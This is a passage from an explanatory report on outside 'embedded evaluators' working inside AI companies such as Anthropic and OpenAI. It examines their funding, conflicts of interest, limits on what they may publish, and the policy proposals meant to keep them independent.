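### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, AI companies have also begun to bring in outsiders, called embedded evaluators, to work alongside their own risk staff. Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would do this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. Embedded evaluators see internal evidence without being employees, so the company doesn't have to pay them in shares. Their independence then depends on who pays them and whether they have any other interest in the company's success.

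METR has gone furthest in avoiding such interests. Six of its staff now have laptops, office space and internal access at Anthropic roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is funded by donations and accepts none from employees of the leading AI companies. Its founder had earlier been open to donations from some of these employees, as long as the donations made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers, according to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. The stricter rule matters more now that Anthropic staff have billions of dollars to give away. If employees could pledge shares to METR, it would have a financial interest in a high share price.

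METR still has some ties to AI companies. It uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, and its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also has to compete with AI companies' pay to hire researchers, which its founder described as a limit on its growth.

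By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for safety evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, about five or six times the cost of replacing the equity of 50 testers with cash. The two companies have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose sales if it angered Anthropic, even if none of its evaluators owned Anthropic shares.

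On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. The conditions quoted in the press apply to organisations, so they don't determine whether an individual evaluator may own shares.

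Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. But Apollo generally asks the companies it assesses to pay a market rate, whatever it finds. METR avoids such fees, and it promises to reduce individuals' conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

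In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says the agreements cover short projects with much less access than employees have. It also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders weren't looking for a quick sale, but an evaluator whose own company might one day be worth billions to the company under review has a conflict of interest much like an employee's. Apollo could face a milder version of this conflict, because it is becoming a for-profit company with a public purpose. If its staff receive shares, the value of those shares will depend partly on contracts with AI companies.

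Companies can also keep outsiders quiet without paying them, by controlling what they publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings and kept only the right to remove narrow kinds of information, such as model designs. METR may publicly object to a removal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical weapons part of Anthropic's August report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

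Another measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from also working at a competitor. This would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on one company's goodwill.

Anthropic likened the METR arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see. Anthropic has said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If all the companies paid into one fund and an independent body picked the evaluators, an evaluator could publish bad news about Anthropic without worrying about its next contract with the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the underlying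 problem in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), when he asked who would pay for the work.

Six companies agreed to use independent outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but it doesn't restrict what those evaluators may own. An ownership ban like the one for financial auditors would be easy to apply to embedded evaluators, since each team has only a handful of people and none of them needs the company's shares to earn a living.
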